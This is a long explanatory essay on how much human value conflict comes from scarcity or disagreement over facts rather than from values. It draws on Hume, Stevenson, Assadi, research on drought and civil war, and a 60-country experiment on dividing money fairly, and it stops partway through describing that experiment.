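# How much value conflict is really disagreement over scarcity or facts

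## Scarcity, facts and values as sources of conflict

A value conflict is a clash between people or groups who want different outcomes because they care about different things. Many disputes that look like value conflicts also have other causes. The parties may be competing for something scarce, or they may disagree about the facts, including what a given policy would do. Philosophers have long asked how much of the conflict would remain without those other causes. The question now matters in practice because the designers of advanced AI systems have to decide whose wishes these systems should follow, and that decision is far easier if most human conflict would fade once people were rich and well informed.

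When a union asks for higher pay and the company refuses, the dispute can come from any of three sources. The company's income may be too small to give both the workers and the owners what they want. This is a scarcity conflict, in which the parties want the same limited goods and would stop if there were enough for all. Or the company may be able to afford the raise but its managers don't believe it, or the union may overestimate how far rents have risen. This is a factual disagreement, a difference in beliefs about how the world is or what an action would cause. But even if there is enough money, the workers already live comfortably, and everybody accepts the same accounts, the two sides may still disagree. The managers may think that people should earn what the market pays for their labour, while the union thinks that they should share in whatever they help to produce. This is a residual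 value conflict, the conflict that would remain if goods were plentiful and the parties agreed on the facts.

Actual wage disputes involve a mix of scarcity, disagreement about facts and disagreement about values. Nobody can tell from the speeches how much each contributes, because negotiators talk about fairness in all three cases.

### Hume on justice and plenty

In *Of Justice* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked readers to imagine that nature gave everyone whatever the greediest appetite could want, without work or risk of shortage. He argued that people in that condition would never have thought of justice, by which he mainly means the rules of property, because they would have no reason to claim things they could replace by reaching out a hand. His evidence is that nobody divides up air and water, although people need them more than anything else. Land is also left undivided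 in large, fertile countries with few inhabitants. Where land is plentiful and water is scarce, people may own the water and leave the land in common, so ownership depends on scarcity, not on the kind of good.

Hume then restores scarcity but imagines that everyone cares as much about others as about themselves. Property again has no use, and he says that families, above all married couples, come close to this. Next he considers extreme want. After a shipwreck, or in a starving city under siege, people seize what will keep them alive, and Hume doubts that anyone would call it a crime. Justice belongs to the wide range between these extremes, where goods are short but work can produce more of them, and where people are generous mostly to those close to them. Hume had already argued in *Of the origin of justice and property* (1740), a chapter of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, that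 justice arises only from people's selfishness and limited generosity, together with nature's scanty provision for their wants. A large enough increase in either generosity or provision would make the rules of justice pointless.

If Hume is right about the passions, nearly all conflict is over scarce goods. In the *Treatise*, he argues that the appetite for goods is the only passion that destroys societies. He thinks vanity, pity and love mostly bind people together, while envy and revenge do harm only at intervals and against particular persons. He therefore holds that once people have settled who owns what, little or nothing remains to be done to bring about perfect harmony.

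That is a very strong claim, and Hume's own text gives reasons to doubt it. He calls the same appetite "insatiable, perpetual, universal". He understands scarcity as a shortage relative to what people want, so if wants grow along with possessions, the imagined plenty never arrives. Air is a poor comparison because nobody wants more of it than they can breathe. Envy is also a problem for the claim, because Hume says that people direct it at those they consider their superiors, and more goods for everyone would leave the ranking unchanged. Economists call a good such as rank, whose worth depends on having more of it than others, a positional good. Hume also mentions religious sects in the English civil wars who held that dominion belongs to the saints, a demand that more goods would not have met.

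A weaker version of the argument holds even if people's appetites are insatiable. Hume observed that departures from equality take more satisfaction from the poor than they add to the rich. The underlying idea is now called diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further unit of a good adds less to a person's satisfaction than the one before. People might therefore always want more but care less and less about getting it, which could be enough to make their conflicts less intense.

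### Stevenson on beliefs and attitudes

Hume's argument concerns goods. The classic treatment of the role of facts is by the American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, a collection whose opening essay dates from 1941. Stevenson distinguished two kinds of disagreement. In a disagreement in belief, two people hold beliefs that cannot both be true, and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged, as when two doctors differ over the cause of an illness. In a disagreement in attitude, one person favours something that the other opposes or favours less, and again neither will let the matter rest. Two friends who want to have dinner together, but at different restaurants, disagree in attitude because they cannot both get what they want.

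The wage dispute is one of Stevenson's own examples. The union and the company may differ in belief about the cost of living or the company's earnings, and they certainly differ in attitude towards the raise. He argued that the disagreement in attitude dominates, for two reasons. First, it determines which facts the two sides argue about. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will reply that this is true but irrelevant, because it changes nobody's mind about wages now. Second, it determines when the argument ends. The union stops pressing its figures on living costs once the company accepts the raise, even if the company still doubts them. But if the two sides agree on every figure and still disagree about the raise, the dispute continues.

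Facts can still change many attitudes, because attitudes often depend on beliefs. A child stops wanting to touch a live coal on learning that it burns. But Stevenson thought two people could share all their beliefs, make no error of reasoning and overlook no evidence, and still be opposed because of temperament, early training or social status. He declined to say how likely this is. He thought the assumption that agreement on the facts always brings agreement in attitude was a useful working rule, because it keeps people looking for mistakes in their beliefs, but that it had no proper support beyond that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Yale denied him tenure, apparently because his book *Ethics and Language* (1944) allowed that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution.

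Stevenson's two categories don't separate conflicts over scarcity from conflicts over values. Two more of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from his 1944 book, show this. A museum curator wants to buy contemporary pictures, while some of the advisers prefer old masters. A boy wants to play football and his mother doesn't want him to, although they agree about the dangers. Both count as disagreements in attitude. But a larger budget would probably end the museum's argument by letting it buy both kinds of picture, if it had the wall space. Neither money nor a better estimate of the risk would settle the football disagreement.

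"Facts" here means non-moral facts, such as what animals feel or how a tax affects employment. With this definition, we don't have to settle whether moral disagreements are conflicts of belief or of attitude. Some philosophers hold that moral convictions are beliefs. On that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* explains, Jane, who thinks that eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it, cannot both be right, just as two people who disagree about the age of the Earth cannot both be right. Others follow Stevenson and see a clash of attitudes. If Jane and Eric agree on all the non-moral facts and still differ, they have a residual value conflict on either theory.

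### Assadi's two reasons for expecting less conflict

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), a paper on the long-term future, brings the two lines of thought together. Assadi worries that competition will push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so their numbers grew and they won the fights over territory, even though early farmers were worse fed and sicker than the foragers they displaced. Rival powers could avoid a repetition by coordinating, which is easier if they want similar things. So it matters whether people's preferences will come to clash less, and Assadi gives two separate reasons why they might.

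One argument concerns selfish preferences and rests on diminishing marginal utility. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi compares a person who goes from $1,000 to $2,000, and may now have enough food, with a person who goes from $1 billion to $2 billion, whose life changes much less. The paper notes that satisfaction is often thought to rise more slowly than the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling adds less than the last. If so, people in a much richer world would gain less from fighting over goods and would be willing to accept a wider range of bargains.

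The other reason concerns preferences about how society should go. Assadi imagines a socialist and a conservative who each want to benefit the public by handing out political literature. They won't pool their money to print more, because each thinks the other's pamphlets are the wrong ones. But they may mostly differ over what would solve social and economic problems, in which case better social science could bring them together. In the interview, for example, he says that people who argue about the right level of tax usually expect different effects on employment, wages and inflation, and that hardly anyone on either side thinks employment is bad. He credits the point to a 1952 paper by Bernard Berelson on democratic theory and public opinion, which he reads as saying that most policy disputes are not conflicts between different values.

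Scarcity and factual disagreement are separate sources of conflict, and resolving one does not resolve the other. Making a socialist and a conservative rich does not bring them closer, because they were not seeking goods for themselves, and better statistics do not help two buyers who want the same house. Neither source explains the conflict when someone objects to how others live and the objection does not depend on a prediction about the consequences.

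Assadi presents both as possibilities. He stresses that the diminishing satisfaction people get from more wealth is a contingent fact about modern human psychology. If it changed, there would be no reason to expect wealth to help. The argument from better information works only if the disputes are largely empirical and reliable evidence turns up. In the interview, he says that knowledge tends to grow but that this can reverse. He also considers whether people might converge on moral questions directly, either by discovering moral facts or because careful reflection leads everyone to the same views, but in the interview he is sceptical that this will happen.

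Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a later work on the long-term future, sets out the case that much apparent moral disagreement is really empirical, and that people with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. But it finds this an unconvincing reason for optimism about moral convergence. Nearly every way of life needs health and money, so people who agree on wanting them may still have quite different plans for using them.

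The claim about scarcity has become a common promise about AI. A 2025 TIME profile of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes his vision of a future in which artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) makes conflicts over scarce resources fade and opens an era of peace and abundance. Abundance here means material wealth per person many times today's. Taken literally, the promise about scarce resources is almost true by definition, because a conflict over scarce goods ends when the goods stop being scarce. But peace follows only if most conflicts are over scarce goods.

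### Changing one source at a time

Measurement can partly settle how much value conflict is really disagreement over scarcity or facts. Hume's thought experiments suggest changing one source of a conflict while holding the others fixed, then seeing how much of the conflict remains.

A made-up tax shows how this works with numbers. Suppose that a group's support for the tax is

support = *w* × (poverty reduced) − (1 − *w*) × (growth lost).

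The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and represents the group's values. A higher *w* means the group cares more about poverty compared with growth. The two quantities in brackets are the group's beliefs about what the tax would do, in points on a common scale. The group favours the tax if the total is positive.

Group A has a weight of 0.6 and believes that the tax would reduce poverty by 10 points and cost 4 points of growth. Its support is 6 − 1.6 = 4.4. Group B has a weight of 0.4 and believes that the tax would reduce poverty by 4 and cost 8 in growth. Its support is 1.6 − 4.8 = −3.2. The gap between them is 7.6. Now let each group keep its values and take on the beliefs of the other:

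| | With A's beliefs (10 and 4) | With B's beliefs (4 and 8) |
|---|---|---|
| A's values (*w* = 0.6) | 4.4 | −0.8 |
| B's values (*w* = 0.4) | 1.6 | −3.2 |
| Gap that remains | 2.8 | 2.4 |

If B adopts A's beliefs, the gap falls from 7.6 to 2.8, so disagreement over facts accounts for 63% of it. If A adopts B's beliefs instead, the gap falls to 2.4, and that share is 68%.

Both percentages are right. They differ because values and beliefs are multiplied together. The groups' beliefs differ by 6 points on poverty and 4 on growth, and A cares more about poverty than B does, so the same change of beliefs moves A by 5.2 points and B by 4.8. Averaging the two results gives 66%, but using the average would be a convention and no more accurate a measurement.

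The truth may also match neither group's beliefs. Once the groups agree on the facts, the remaining gap between their scores is 0.2 (the difference between their weights) times the sum of poverty reduced and growth lost, so the difference in values matters more when the tax has bigger effects. But the size of the gap does not determine whether the groups will clash over the tax. Suppose the tax would in fact reduce poverty and growth by 6 points each. The remaining gap is 2.4, the same as when both groups held B's beliefs. Both groups opposed the tax under those beliefs, but with the true figures A scores it 1.2 and B scores it −1.2, so they vote on opposite sides.

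The same formula also covers abundance. In a society with hardly any poverty left to reduce and hardly any need for more growth, both quantities might shrink to 1, and the gap to 0.4. Nobody's values would have changed, but the dispute would have died down because little was at stake. It could return if the stakes rose again.

This split assumes that values and beliefs vary separately, which isn't always true. Suppose that B's members expect heavy losses of growth because they prize growth and readily believe any warning about it, and that A's hopes for the poor have a similar origin. Giving both groups the same weight would then bring their beliefs together too and close the whole gap, so values would account for 100% of the conflict. Swapping beliefs still closes 63 or 68% of the gap, so the shares add up to far more than 100%. No one can say how much of the conflict is factual without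 finding out which causes which. Beliefs can also shape values, as with Stevenson's child and the live coal. If learning the facts changes what people care about, agreement on the facts will close more of the gap than the table suggests.

### Why the remainder matters for AI

An alignment target is a description of the values, wishes or rules that designers mean an AI system to follow. If little conflict would remain once people had plenty and agreed on the facts, a designer can aim at something like "what people would want if they were well informed" and leave most of the reconciling to economic growth and good evidence. If a lot would remain, well-informed people would still want incompatible things, and the designer has to add a rule about whose wishes prevail or how to compromise between them. In the tax example, with the facts agreed at 6 and 6, a system that tries to carry out the informed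 wishes of both groups faces equally strong demands for and against the tax. A designer who overestimates the remaining conflict will build elaborate bargaining procedures for disputes that a decent forecast could have ended. One who underestimates it may build a system that treats a considered refusal as a misunderstanding.

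## Drought, lost income and armed violence

Hume could only imagine changing one source of conflict while leaving the others alone, but the weather sometimes changes one and leaves most others as they were, which economists call a natural experiment. When the rains fail in a farming country, harvests and incomes fall within months, while people keep the same religion and language and want the same government. If violence then rises, the lost income is a likely explanation and a change in values is an unlikely one.

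Comparing poor years with violent ones would prove much less than comparing dry years with violent ones, because war itself makes countries poor. *Climate change and conflict*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's summary of their own research, cites an estimate that a typical civil war shrinks the economy by 15%. Bad government could also cause both slow growth and rebellion. But rebellion doesn't cause drought, so if violence reliably follows dry years, the weather must be influencing the violence.

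### Rainfall and civil war in Africa

*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) applied this idea to 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa depend on rain, and in the median country only 1% of cropland was irrigated. The study counted a civil conflict in any year when fighting between a government and an armed opponent, over territory or control of the state, caused at least 25 battle deaths. By that standard, the average country had a civil conflict in 27% of years.

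The economists first estimated how much rainfall affects a country's economic growth. A typical change in rainfall, about 20% from one year to the next, changed growth in income per person by roughly one percentage point in the same year. They then tested whether conflict followed changes in the part of growth that rainfall predicted. This excludes growth lost because of war or bad government. They also compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, including differences in religion and culture, could not produce the result.

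A fall in growth of five percentage points raised the likelihood of conflict in the following year by more than 12 points, nearly half of the average likelihood of 27%. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error that implies a range of about 2 to 24 points. As a check, the economists tested whether this year's growth was related to next year's rain, which could not have affected it, and found no relationship.

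They also found that lost growth raised the risk of conflict about as much in democracies as in dictatorships, and about as much in ethnically diverse countries as in uniform ones. If hostility between ethnic groups were what turned hardship into war, lost growth should raise the risk more in diverse countries. The estimate for ethnic diversity is too imprecise to rule out such a difference.

Rainfall predicts African growth only loosely, which makes the method's second step unreliable. An ordinary comparison of growth and conflict in the same data shows almost no relationship. The method also assumes that rain affects war only through income. *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict* (Koubi 2025), a review of the field, notes that later researchers questioned this assumption because drought also makes people migrate, which may cause trouble where they arrive.

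Researchers also disagree about what counts as a bad year. Rainfall tends to return to its average, so a fall from one year to the next can mean either a drought or an ordinary year after a very wet one. Ciccone, in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a comment on the 2004 paper, argued that higher levels of rainfall go with more conflict. *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict*, a reply by Miguel and Satyanath, attributes that result to faulty computer code and outdated conflict data, and reports that it does not survive obvious checks. But the original paper had already noted that the effect was not always statistically significant when using levels of rainfall instead of changes. The 2004 study is therefore better evidence that lost income can lead to war than of how often it does.

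### How large the effect is

Several hundred studies have since looked for links between climate and violence, and a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, gives a steadier estimate than any one of them. The largest, *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson, Hsiang and Miguel, 2024), covers 80 studies. To make them comparable, the economists measured changes in weather in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the weather in a place normally varies. A worsening of one standard deviation, such as a hotter or drier year, raises violence between groups by about 2.5%, according to *Does climate change cause conflict*, an article from the International Growth Centre, a research organisation. Burke and colleagues project that the changes in climate expected by 2050 will increase group conflict by 4.9 to 9.8% and violence between individuals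 by 3.8 to 7.6%.

These figures are about four-fifths lower than the same researchers' earlier ones, though Burke and colleagues call the new estimates "somewhat smaller". Their 2013 analysis of 60 studies found that a change of one standard deviation raised group conflict by 14%. (Koubi mistakenly gives this as 14% per degree Celsius.) In 2015 they put the effect of temperature at 11.3%.

The sample is probably part of the explanation. Early studies of a new subject tend to overstate effects, because journals prefer striking results and there are few unremarkable ones yet to balance them. The new analysis covers 80 studies, compared with 60 in 2013, and the literature it draws on has roughly doubled in a decade. Scale also matters. The 2024 paper shows that the same data can give different results depending on how large an area and how long a period each observation covers.

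A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, led by the statistician Tyler Bagwell, used El Niño to help separate drought from other effects of the weather. El Niño is the warm phase of a cycle in the tropical Pacific, and it dries out some regions while bringing extra rain to others. The team used news reports to map more than 500 outbreaks of armed conflict between 1950 and 2023, according to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*. Conflicts began more often during El Niño than during La Niña, the cold phase, but mainly in the regions that El Niño dries. The team found no credible link in regions where it brings rain. El Niño's effects on world food prices, for example, reach wet and dry regions alike, so the difference between them suggests that drought itself plays a role.

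But a simple account of scarcity would not predict some of the study's results. The risk did not keep rising with a region's exposure to El Niño, which suggests a threshold. And both phases of the Indian Ocean Dipole, a similar seesaw of sea temperatures, raised the risk in places such as the Horn of Africa, although they bring opposite weather. Sylvia Dee, a climate scientist on the team, suggests that the rapid switching between phases may raise the risk.

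Whether drought leads to more violence also depends on the place. *Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk* (Michelini, 2025) tested 66 local conditions that earlier researchers had thought important, such as population, farming and the quality of government, using worldwide data from 1991 to 2015. It repeated the analysis for eight regions, three types of violence, and many sizes of area and lengths of time, looking for patterns that kept appearing. The only one it found was that drought made fighting deadlier where the risk of conflict was already high.

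Even that pattern is faint, reaching statistical significance in 17.7% of the versions of the analysis, where chance alone could produce up to 10%. In a typical version, each extra percentage point of prior risk increased the effect of drought on deaths by 0.25%, so a place with 20 points more risk would see an effect only about 5% larger. Poverty or bad government may still matter, but if so, they seem to work by making conflict likely in the first place. Drought mostly adds deaths to conflicts that have other causes, which could be scarcity, disagreement over facts or opposed values, so its effect on deaths doesn't show what people are fighting about.

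### How lost income leads to fighting

Economists' favourite explanation is that hard times make recruits cheaper. Suppose a farm labourer earns three dollars a day. An armed group has to offer more than that to make up for the danger. After a failed harvest, the labourer may earn one dollar or nothing, so the group can offer much less. Miguel and colleagues think this happened in many African wars, where militias recruited young men without work. They quote a journalist who described Sekou Conneh, the leader of Liberia's main rebel movement, as a businessman who sometimes remembered to make a short speech about democracy.

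This mechanism works just as well for a commander who, unlike Conneh, is fighting for independence or for a faith. His recruits want an income, but the movement may have an aim that money can't satisfy. A good harvest could then empty the ranks without settling the dispute, so the violence depends on scarcity even if the underlying conflict is about something else.

The same is true of a second mechanism, the weakening of the state. When farmers earn less they pay less tax, and the government has less money for soldiers, roads and public services. Miguel and colleagues discuss the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, who found that poor countries have more civil wars and attributed this to weak armies and bad roads rather than to cheap recruits. The 2004 results fit both explanations, though neither explains what the rebels want. The two can easily operate together, because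 a weak army gives rebels an opportunity to fight and lost wages make men more willing to join them.

Competition for land and water is different because the parties are fighting over the scarce resource itself. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, herders move with their animals through the year and often share land with settled farmers. When the rains fail on their usual pastures, the herders take their animals onto farmland, and fights break out. Koubi reports a study by Eberle and colleagues (2020) that found a 1°C rise in temperature increased the likelihood of conflict by 54% in areas where farmers and herders live side by side, but by only 17% elsewhere. Since heat and lost wages affect both kinds of area, the difference roughly measures how much competition for land adds to the effect.

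Fishing provides a parallel. Warmer seas reduce the catch off East Africa and increase it in the South China Sea. According to research that Koubi cites, piracy rises with sea temperature off East Africa and falls with it in the South China Sea. It's hard to see how a change in values could produce that pattern.

Scarcity doesn't have to end in violence, though. Burke and colleagues describe work by Eoin McGuirk and Nathan Nunn on the same clashes between farmers and herders, which finds that lack of rain causes less fighting where herders have more representation in the national government. The grass is just as short, but the herders have another way to press their claims. Governments also mostly negotiate over shared rivers. Egypt gets 90% of its fresh water from the Nile and fears that Ethiopia's great dam will leave it short in droughts, yet Koubi finds that countries in this position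 often cooperate, and that the history of such disputes does not support talk of inevitable "water wars". (Land that people hold sacred is another matter, since more land elsewhere is no substitute for it.)

Heat can also make people more aggressive for reasons unrelated to scarcity. Koubi describes a study of 38,870 Major League Baseball games in which pitchers hit batters more often on hot days, even after accounting for the pitcher's skill and the importance of the game. Burke and colleagues report a laboratory experiment in which Ingvild Almås and others had people in Nairobi and Berkeley play economic games in rooms of different temperatures. One of the games, Joy of Destruction, measures willingness to harm other players. In Nairobi, members of politically disadvantaged ethnic groups became more destructive in the heat.

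Evidence from crime is less clear. Koubi also cites a study of 15 large American cities over 14 years, in which 94% of the correlations between temperature and crime were statistically insignificant. Still, if heat has even a modest direct effect on violence, estimates based on temperature, which make up much of the literature, overstate how much violence comes from lost income. Rainfall studies are less affected by this problem, though dry years are often hot.

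### Richer prizes and more violence

So far, less wealth has meant more fighting. But more wealth can also increase fighting, by giving people something more valuable to fight over. The standard comparison is Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas's (2013) study of coffee and oil in Colombia. Growing coffee takes many workers, so when its price falls, rural wages fall and armed groups can recruit more cheaply. Oil production employs few people, so when the oil price rises, most families near the wells earn no more than before, but there is more money for armed groups to steal or extort. Violence rose in the coffee districts when coffee prices fell, and in the oil districts when oil prices rose.

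Vanden Eynde and Vargas, in *Climate change, natural resources, and conflict*, find the same contrast in the wider literature, which includes a meta-analysis of commodity prices by Blair and colleagues (2021). Higher prices for oil and minerals have repeatedly made violence worse in the places that produce them, especially where production employs few people or the product is easy to loot. Higher prices for labour-intensive crops often reduce violence. Averaging over all commodities would mix these two effects and could easily make it look as if prices don't matter.

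The type of resource also affects the kind of violence. Vanden Eynde and Vargas cite research on gold and coltan, a bulky ore used in electronics. Armed groups run protection rackets at coltan mines, where they can see what leaves. Gold is easy to hide, so the groups move to the settlements and tax what the miners spend.

Similarly, a poor harvest can reduce violence in the weeks that follow. *Climate, Crops, and Postharvest Conflict* (2023) found that in croplands where El Niño tends to reduce yields, a moderate El Niño lowered violence against civilians by just over 3% in the early post-harvest season, and fighting between armed groups by just under 3%. The likely reasons are that farmers have less food to steal and armed groups have less to feed their fighters. This is compatible with the 2026 finding that El Niño raises the risk of war in dry regions, because that study counts new conflicts,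 whereas this one counts attacks during the season when there is normally most to take. A drought could well increase the first and reduce the second.

Koubi gives further examples of violence in good years. Cattle raids in semi-arid parts of Africa are more common when rain is plentiful, because the animals are healthier and worth more and the rain washes away the raiders' tracks. In north-eastern Nigeria, the Islamist group Boko Haram has attacked farmers for produce to eat or sell.

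These cases show that an increase in wealth doesn't always reduce fighting. The effect depends on whether the new wealth reaches people as income they would lose by going to war, or lies in one place where the winner can take it. The cases are still consistent with the idea that scarcity causes conflict. An oil field remains scarce even if its value doubles, since there is only one and whoever holds it excludes the others.

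### Insurance, paid work and cash

A government can replace the income that people lose to drought. Studies of programmes that do this are the closest available test of whether relief from scarcity prevents violence. Burke and colleagues describe three such studies with the same design. Each measures how strongly violence is related to the weather before and after a programme begins, and compares places that received the programme with places that did not.

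Thiemo Fetzer (2020) studied India's employment guarantee, which gives rural people a right to paid public work. Before the programme, poor monsoons led to more violence in the Naxalite rebellion, a long-running Maoist insurgency. The link weakened where the programme was available. This closely fits the idea that lost income makes recruits cheaper, because a guaranteed wage sets a minimum for what a rebel group has to offer. The link could weaken without any change in the insurgents' aims.

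In Mexico, Teevrat Garg and colleagues studied Progresa, a programme of cash payments to poor families. The programme initially reduced the effect of hot weather on homicide, but the effect returned to its original level over the next five years. The reason isn't clear. Heat may affect homicide more directly than it affects other kinds of violence, and money does little about heat. In the third study, cash payments in Indonesia weakened the link between rainfall and suicide. That is good evidence that the payments relieved distress, but it isn't direct evidence about conflict between people.

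Irrigation and hardier crops have similar effects to cash. In Indonesia, Nicolas Gatti and colleagues found that rainfall affected violence much less in irrigated areas. In China between 1470 and 1900, according to Ruixue Jia, droughts caused fewer peasant revolts after farmers adopted the sweet potato, which survives dry weather. The Chinese case usefully adds to the modern ones because it covers centuries and nobody introduced the sweet potato as a welfare programme.

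Livestock insurance in East Africa comes closest to simply replacing lost wealth. Index insurance pays herders automatically when an outside measure, such as satellite images of vegetation, shows that pasture has failed, so the insurer doesn't have to verify every dead cow across a vast dry region. Vanden Eynde and Vargas cite Gehring and Schaudt (2023) as evidence that such insurance can break the link between drought and recruitment. They also cite a warning from Jensen and colleagues (2025) that insurance which steadies incomes in bad years may encourage predatory attacks in good ones. The evidence on food aid is mixed for a similar reason, since armed groups can seize the food.

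Together these studies are strong evidence that lost income causes some violence, because restoring the income reduces the effect of drought on violence. But they measure how violence responds to the weather, not how much violence there is. Suppose a district has ten attacks in a normal year and twelve in a drought year. A programme that fully replaced the lost income would bring the drought figure down to ten, which would count as a complete success even though ten attacks remained.

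### What the rebels are asking for

The demands of armed groups can help explain those remaining attacks. If a drought leads rebels to ask for food, grazing rights or a larger share of public money, scarcity has become part of the dispute. If they keep demanding independence or religious law in the same terms, the drought has only helped them recruit. In *Conflict in a warming world*, D'Amico (2025) examines how climate shocks influence rebels' demands and violence, and whether peace agreements reflect the change. Demands are imperfect evidence of people's aims, since a movement may ask for what it thinks it can get, but they are better evidence than a count of battles.

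The natural experiment also assumes that a drought doesn't change people's values, which is open to some doubt. Xie, Hao and colleagues, in *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, cite studies of individuals which found that during droughts people become less altruistic, more openly hostile to outsiders and more willing to support political violence. This fits Hume's view that extreme want suspends the rules of justice. If these attitudes return to normal when the drought ends, they are best seen as effects of scarcity. If they persist, a temporary shortage has created a lasting conflict of values that later plenty would not resolve.

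### Objections to the evidence

Many researchers think the literature as a whole has exaggerated the role of climate, partly because scholars and journalists go to places where there is fighting and may then find a drought to explain it. Syria is the best-known example. Early accounts treated drought as a leading cause of its civil war. Xie and colleagues credit later critics with debunking the strongest of these claims, although more recent evidence suggests that low rainfall was one cause and that others were probably more important.

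Halvard Buhaug and colleagues made a related criticism of the 2013 meta-analysis, which they thought overstated the effect of temperature. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel replied in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses* (2014). The estimate in the larger 2024 analysis is smaller and much closer to the critics' view, but it is still highly statistically significant, which supports the existence of an effect. Global studies such as Michelini's and Bagwell's avoid the problem of hand-picked cases, and they also find an effect, though a small or patchy one.

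The choice of scale is harder to deal with. A study of whole countries can blend a drought in the north with a riot in the south, while a study of small squares on a map can miss young men from a parched village joining a war 200 kilometres away. Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* reports that the threshold in the 2026 study changed when the team moved between large and small areas. Michelini ran the analysis at every scale and kept only the results that held across them, which guards against flukes but may also discard real effects that exist at only one scale.

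Other critics accept that the effect exists but think it is minor. Stanford University's *Does climate change cause armed conflict?* describes a study in *Nature* in which experts from several fields estimated that climate had influenced between 3 and 20% of armed conflict risk over the past century. *Modelling armed conflict risk under climate change with machine learning*, which used data for 2000 to 2015, similarly ranked stable background conditions first and unusual weather second. Justin Mankin, one of the scientists behind the 2026 study, told Inside Climate News that social, economic and political factors are far stronger causes of conflict than climate.

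Mankin is probably right, but this doesn't mean that scarcity is a minor cause. He lists economic development and inequality between groups among the stronger factors, and a country with little development is short of nearly everything, in wet years as well as dry ones. The experts were ranking the weather against other causes, which included permanent poverty.

### A small increase in a large risk

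The figure of 2.5% invites a similar mistake. Suppose that a country has a 4% chance each year that a major civil war will begin, which was the average in the African data of 2004 for wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. A year of bad weather raises this risk by 2.5% of itself, not by 2.5 percentage points:

4% × 1.025 = 4.1%

About 40 wars would begin in 1,000 such years with normal weather, and about 41 in 1,000 with bad weather. The estimate concerns only the additional war. The other 40 also began in poor countries, and some or all of them may have been about land, jobs or oil, so scarcity may explain more than one war in 41. The additional war may not have been about scarce goods, since heat may have contributed to it, or the drought may have helped a separatist movement to recruit.

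To find the share of wars that are about scarcity, we would have to see the same countries with plenty for everyone, and even the best rainy seasons have never brought that about. We can't fill this gap by extrapolating from the existing estimates. In the 2004 study, each additional percentage point of growth reduced the likelihood of conflict in the following year by 2.55 points. Taken literally, this means that about 11 points of additional growth would reduce the likelihood of conflict from 27% to zero, ending civil war in Africa within a year. A relationship that holds for ordinary good and bad harvests clearly can't continue that far, and the data don't show where it would stop.

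## Dividing money in 60 countries when the facts are fixed

An experiment, unlike a drought, can give everyone the same facts. Four economists used one to study why some countries tolerate much more inequality than others. The United States, for example, has a wider gap between rich and poor than Norway, and its government does less to narrow it. Americans and Norwegians may have different ideas of fairness. Or they may agree that hard work should be rewarded and luck shouldn't, and disagree only about which of the two made the rich rich. Asking people about taxes can't separate these explanations, because their answers also depend on what they believe about the economy.

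*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) replaced that picture with a small, fully described case. It separates values from beliefs more cleanly than any other study on this scale. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version in September 2026.

### A decision about six dollars

In 2018 the polling company Gallup included the experiment in its World Poll, which interviews representative samples of each country's population. More than 65,000 people took part, at least 1,000 in each of 60 countries that together make up 80% of the world's population. The economists call the participants spectators because they decide how to pay other people and have no stake in the result.

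Workers on an online labour platform did a short job for a small fee, knowing that a third party would decide the rest of their pay. The economists matched them in pairs and provisionally assigned $6 to one worker and nothing to the other. A spectator heard about one pair and the reason for the difference, and could leave the money where it was, move some of it, or divide it equally. The workers received whatever the spectator chose. *Fairness Across the World* (2019), the economists' plan in the AEA RCT Registry, specifies that spectators are told that their choice, unlike an answer to an ordinary survey question, has real consequences.

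A computer assigned each spectator at random to one of three versions:

| Version | Why one worker has the $6 | Cost of moving money | Possible divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | A lottery | None | $6 and $0, $4.50 and $1.50, or $3 and $3 |
| Merit | Higher productivity | None | The same |
| Cost | A lottery | Half of what the spectator takes | $6 and $0, $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 and $2 |

In a real dispute over a manager's salary, one person may think the manager earned it through skill and another may think it came from family connections. The spectators can't disagree about this because they are told how the money was assigned. In the merit version it went to the better worker, and in the luck version a lottery decided. They also know exactly what a transfer costs. If a spectator in Nigeria and one in Norway choose differently when given the same choice and the same explanation, they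 probably have different ideas about what is fair.

In an early draft of the study, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Across the World*, describe the decision with a simple model. The spectator picks *y*, the amount that goes to the worker who had nothing, to make this expression as large as possible:

*V*(*y*) = −β(*y* − *m*)² − (*cy*)²

Here *m* is the amount the spectator thinks fair, β is the weight they put on fairness compared with avoiding waste, and *c* is the cost of moving money. Moving money is free in the luck and merit versions, so *c* is zero, the best choice is *y* = *m*, and the transfers directly measure what people think is fair. If *c* is 1, the best choice is *m*β/(β + 1). Someone who thinks $3 is fair would transfer $1.50 if their β is 1 and $2.70 if it is 9. People who cut their transfers less when there is a cost therefore care more about fairness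 compared with waste.

### Three views of fairness

An egalitarian wants both workers to have the same amount, whatever caused the difference. A meritocrat accepts a difference due to performance but wants to correct one due to luck. A libertarian, in the economists' sense, accepts both as long as the procedure was fair. These labels describe how people divide money, not their whole political outlook.

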